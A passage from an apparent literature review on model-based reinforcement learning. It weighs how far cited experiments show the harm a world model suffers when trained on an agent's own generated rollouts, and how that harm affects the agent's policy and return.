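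None of the experiments in this section does all of this. Ketz and colleagues come closest, but they brought back real recordings of every game and did not compare their model with one that kept them. Venkatraman measured both prediction and control over several rounds, but used real states as the targets. These experiments therefore do not measure how quickly a world model would get worse when trained on its own rollouts, or how much this would harm its policy.

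The regression, text and image experiments that Xie and Hu review can't show what happens when an agent's generated experience is fed back into its world model, because no policy in them searches the model for actions whose value it overestimates and fills the next training set with the results. The agent's return could also fall by less or more than the model's accuracy, as Talvitie's golf game and Smolyanskiy and Shock's landing task suggest.
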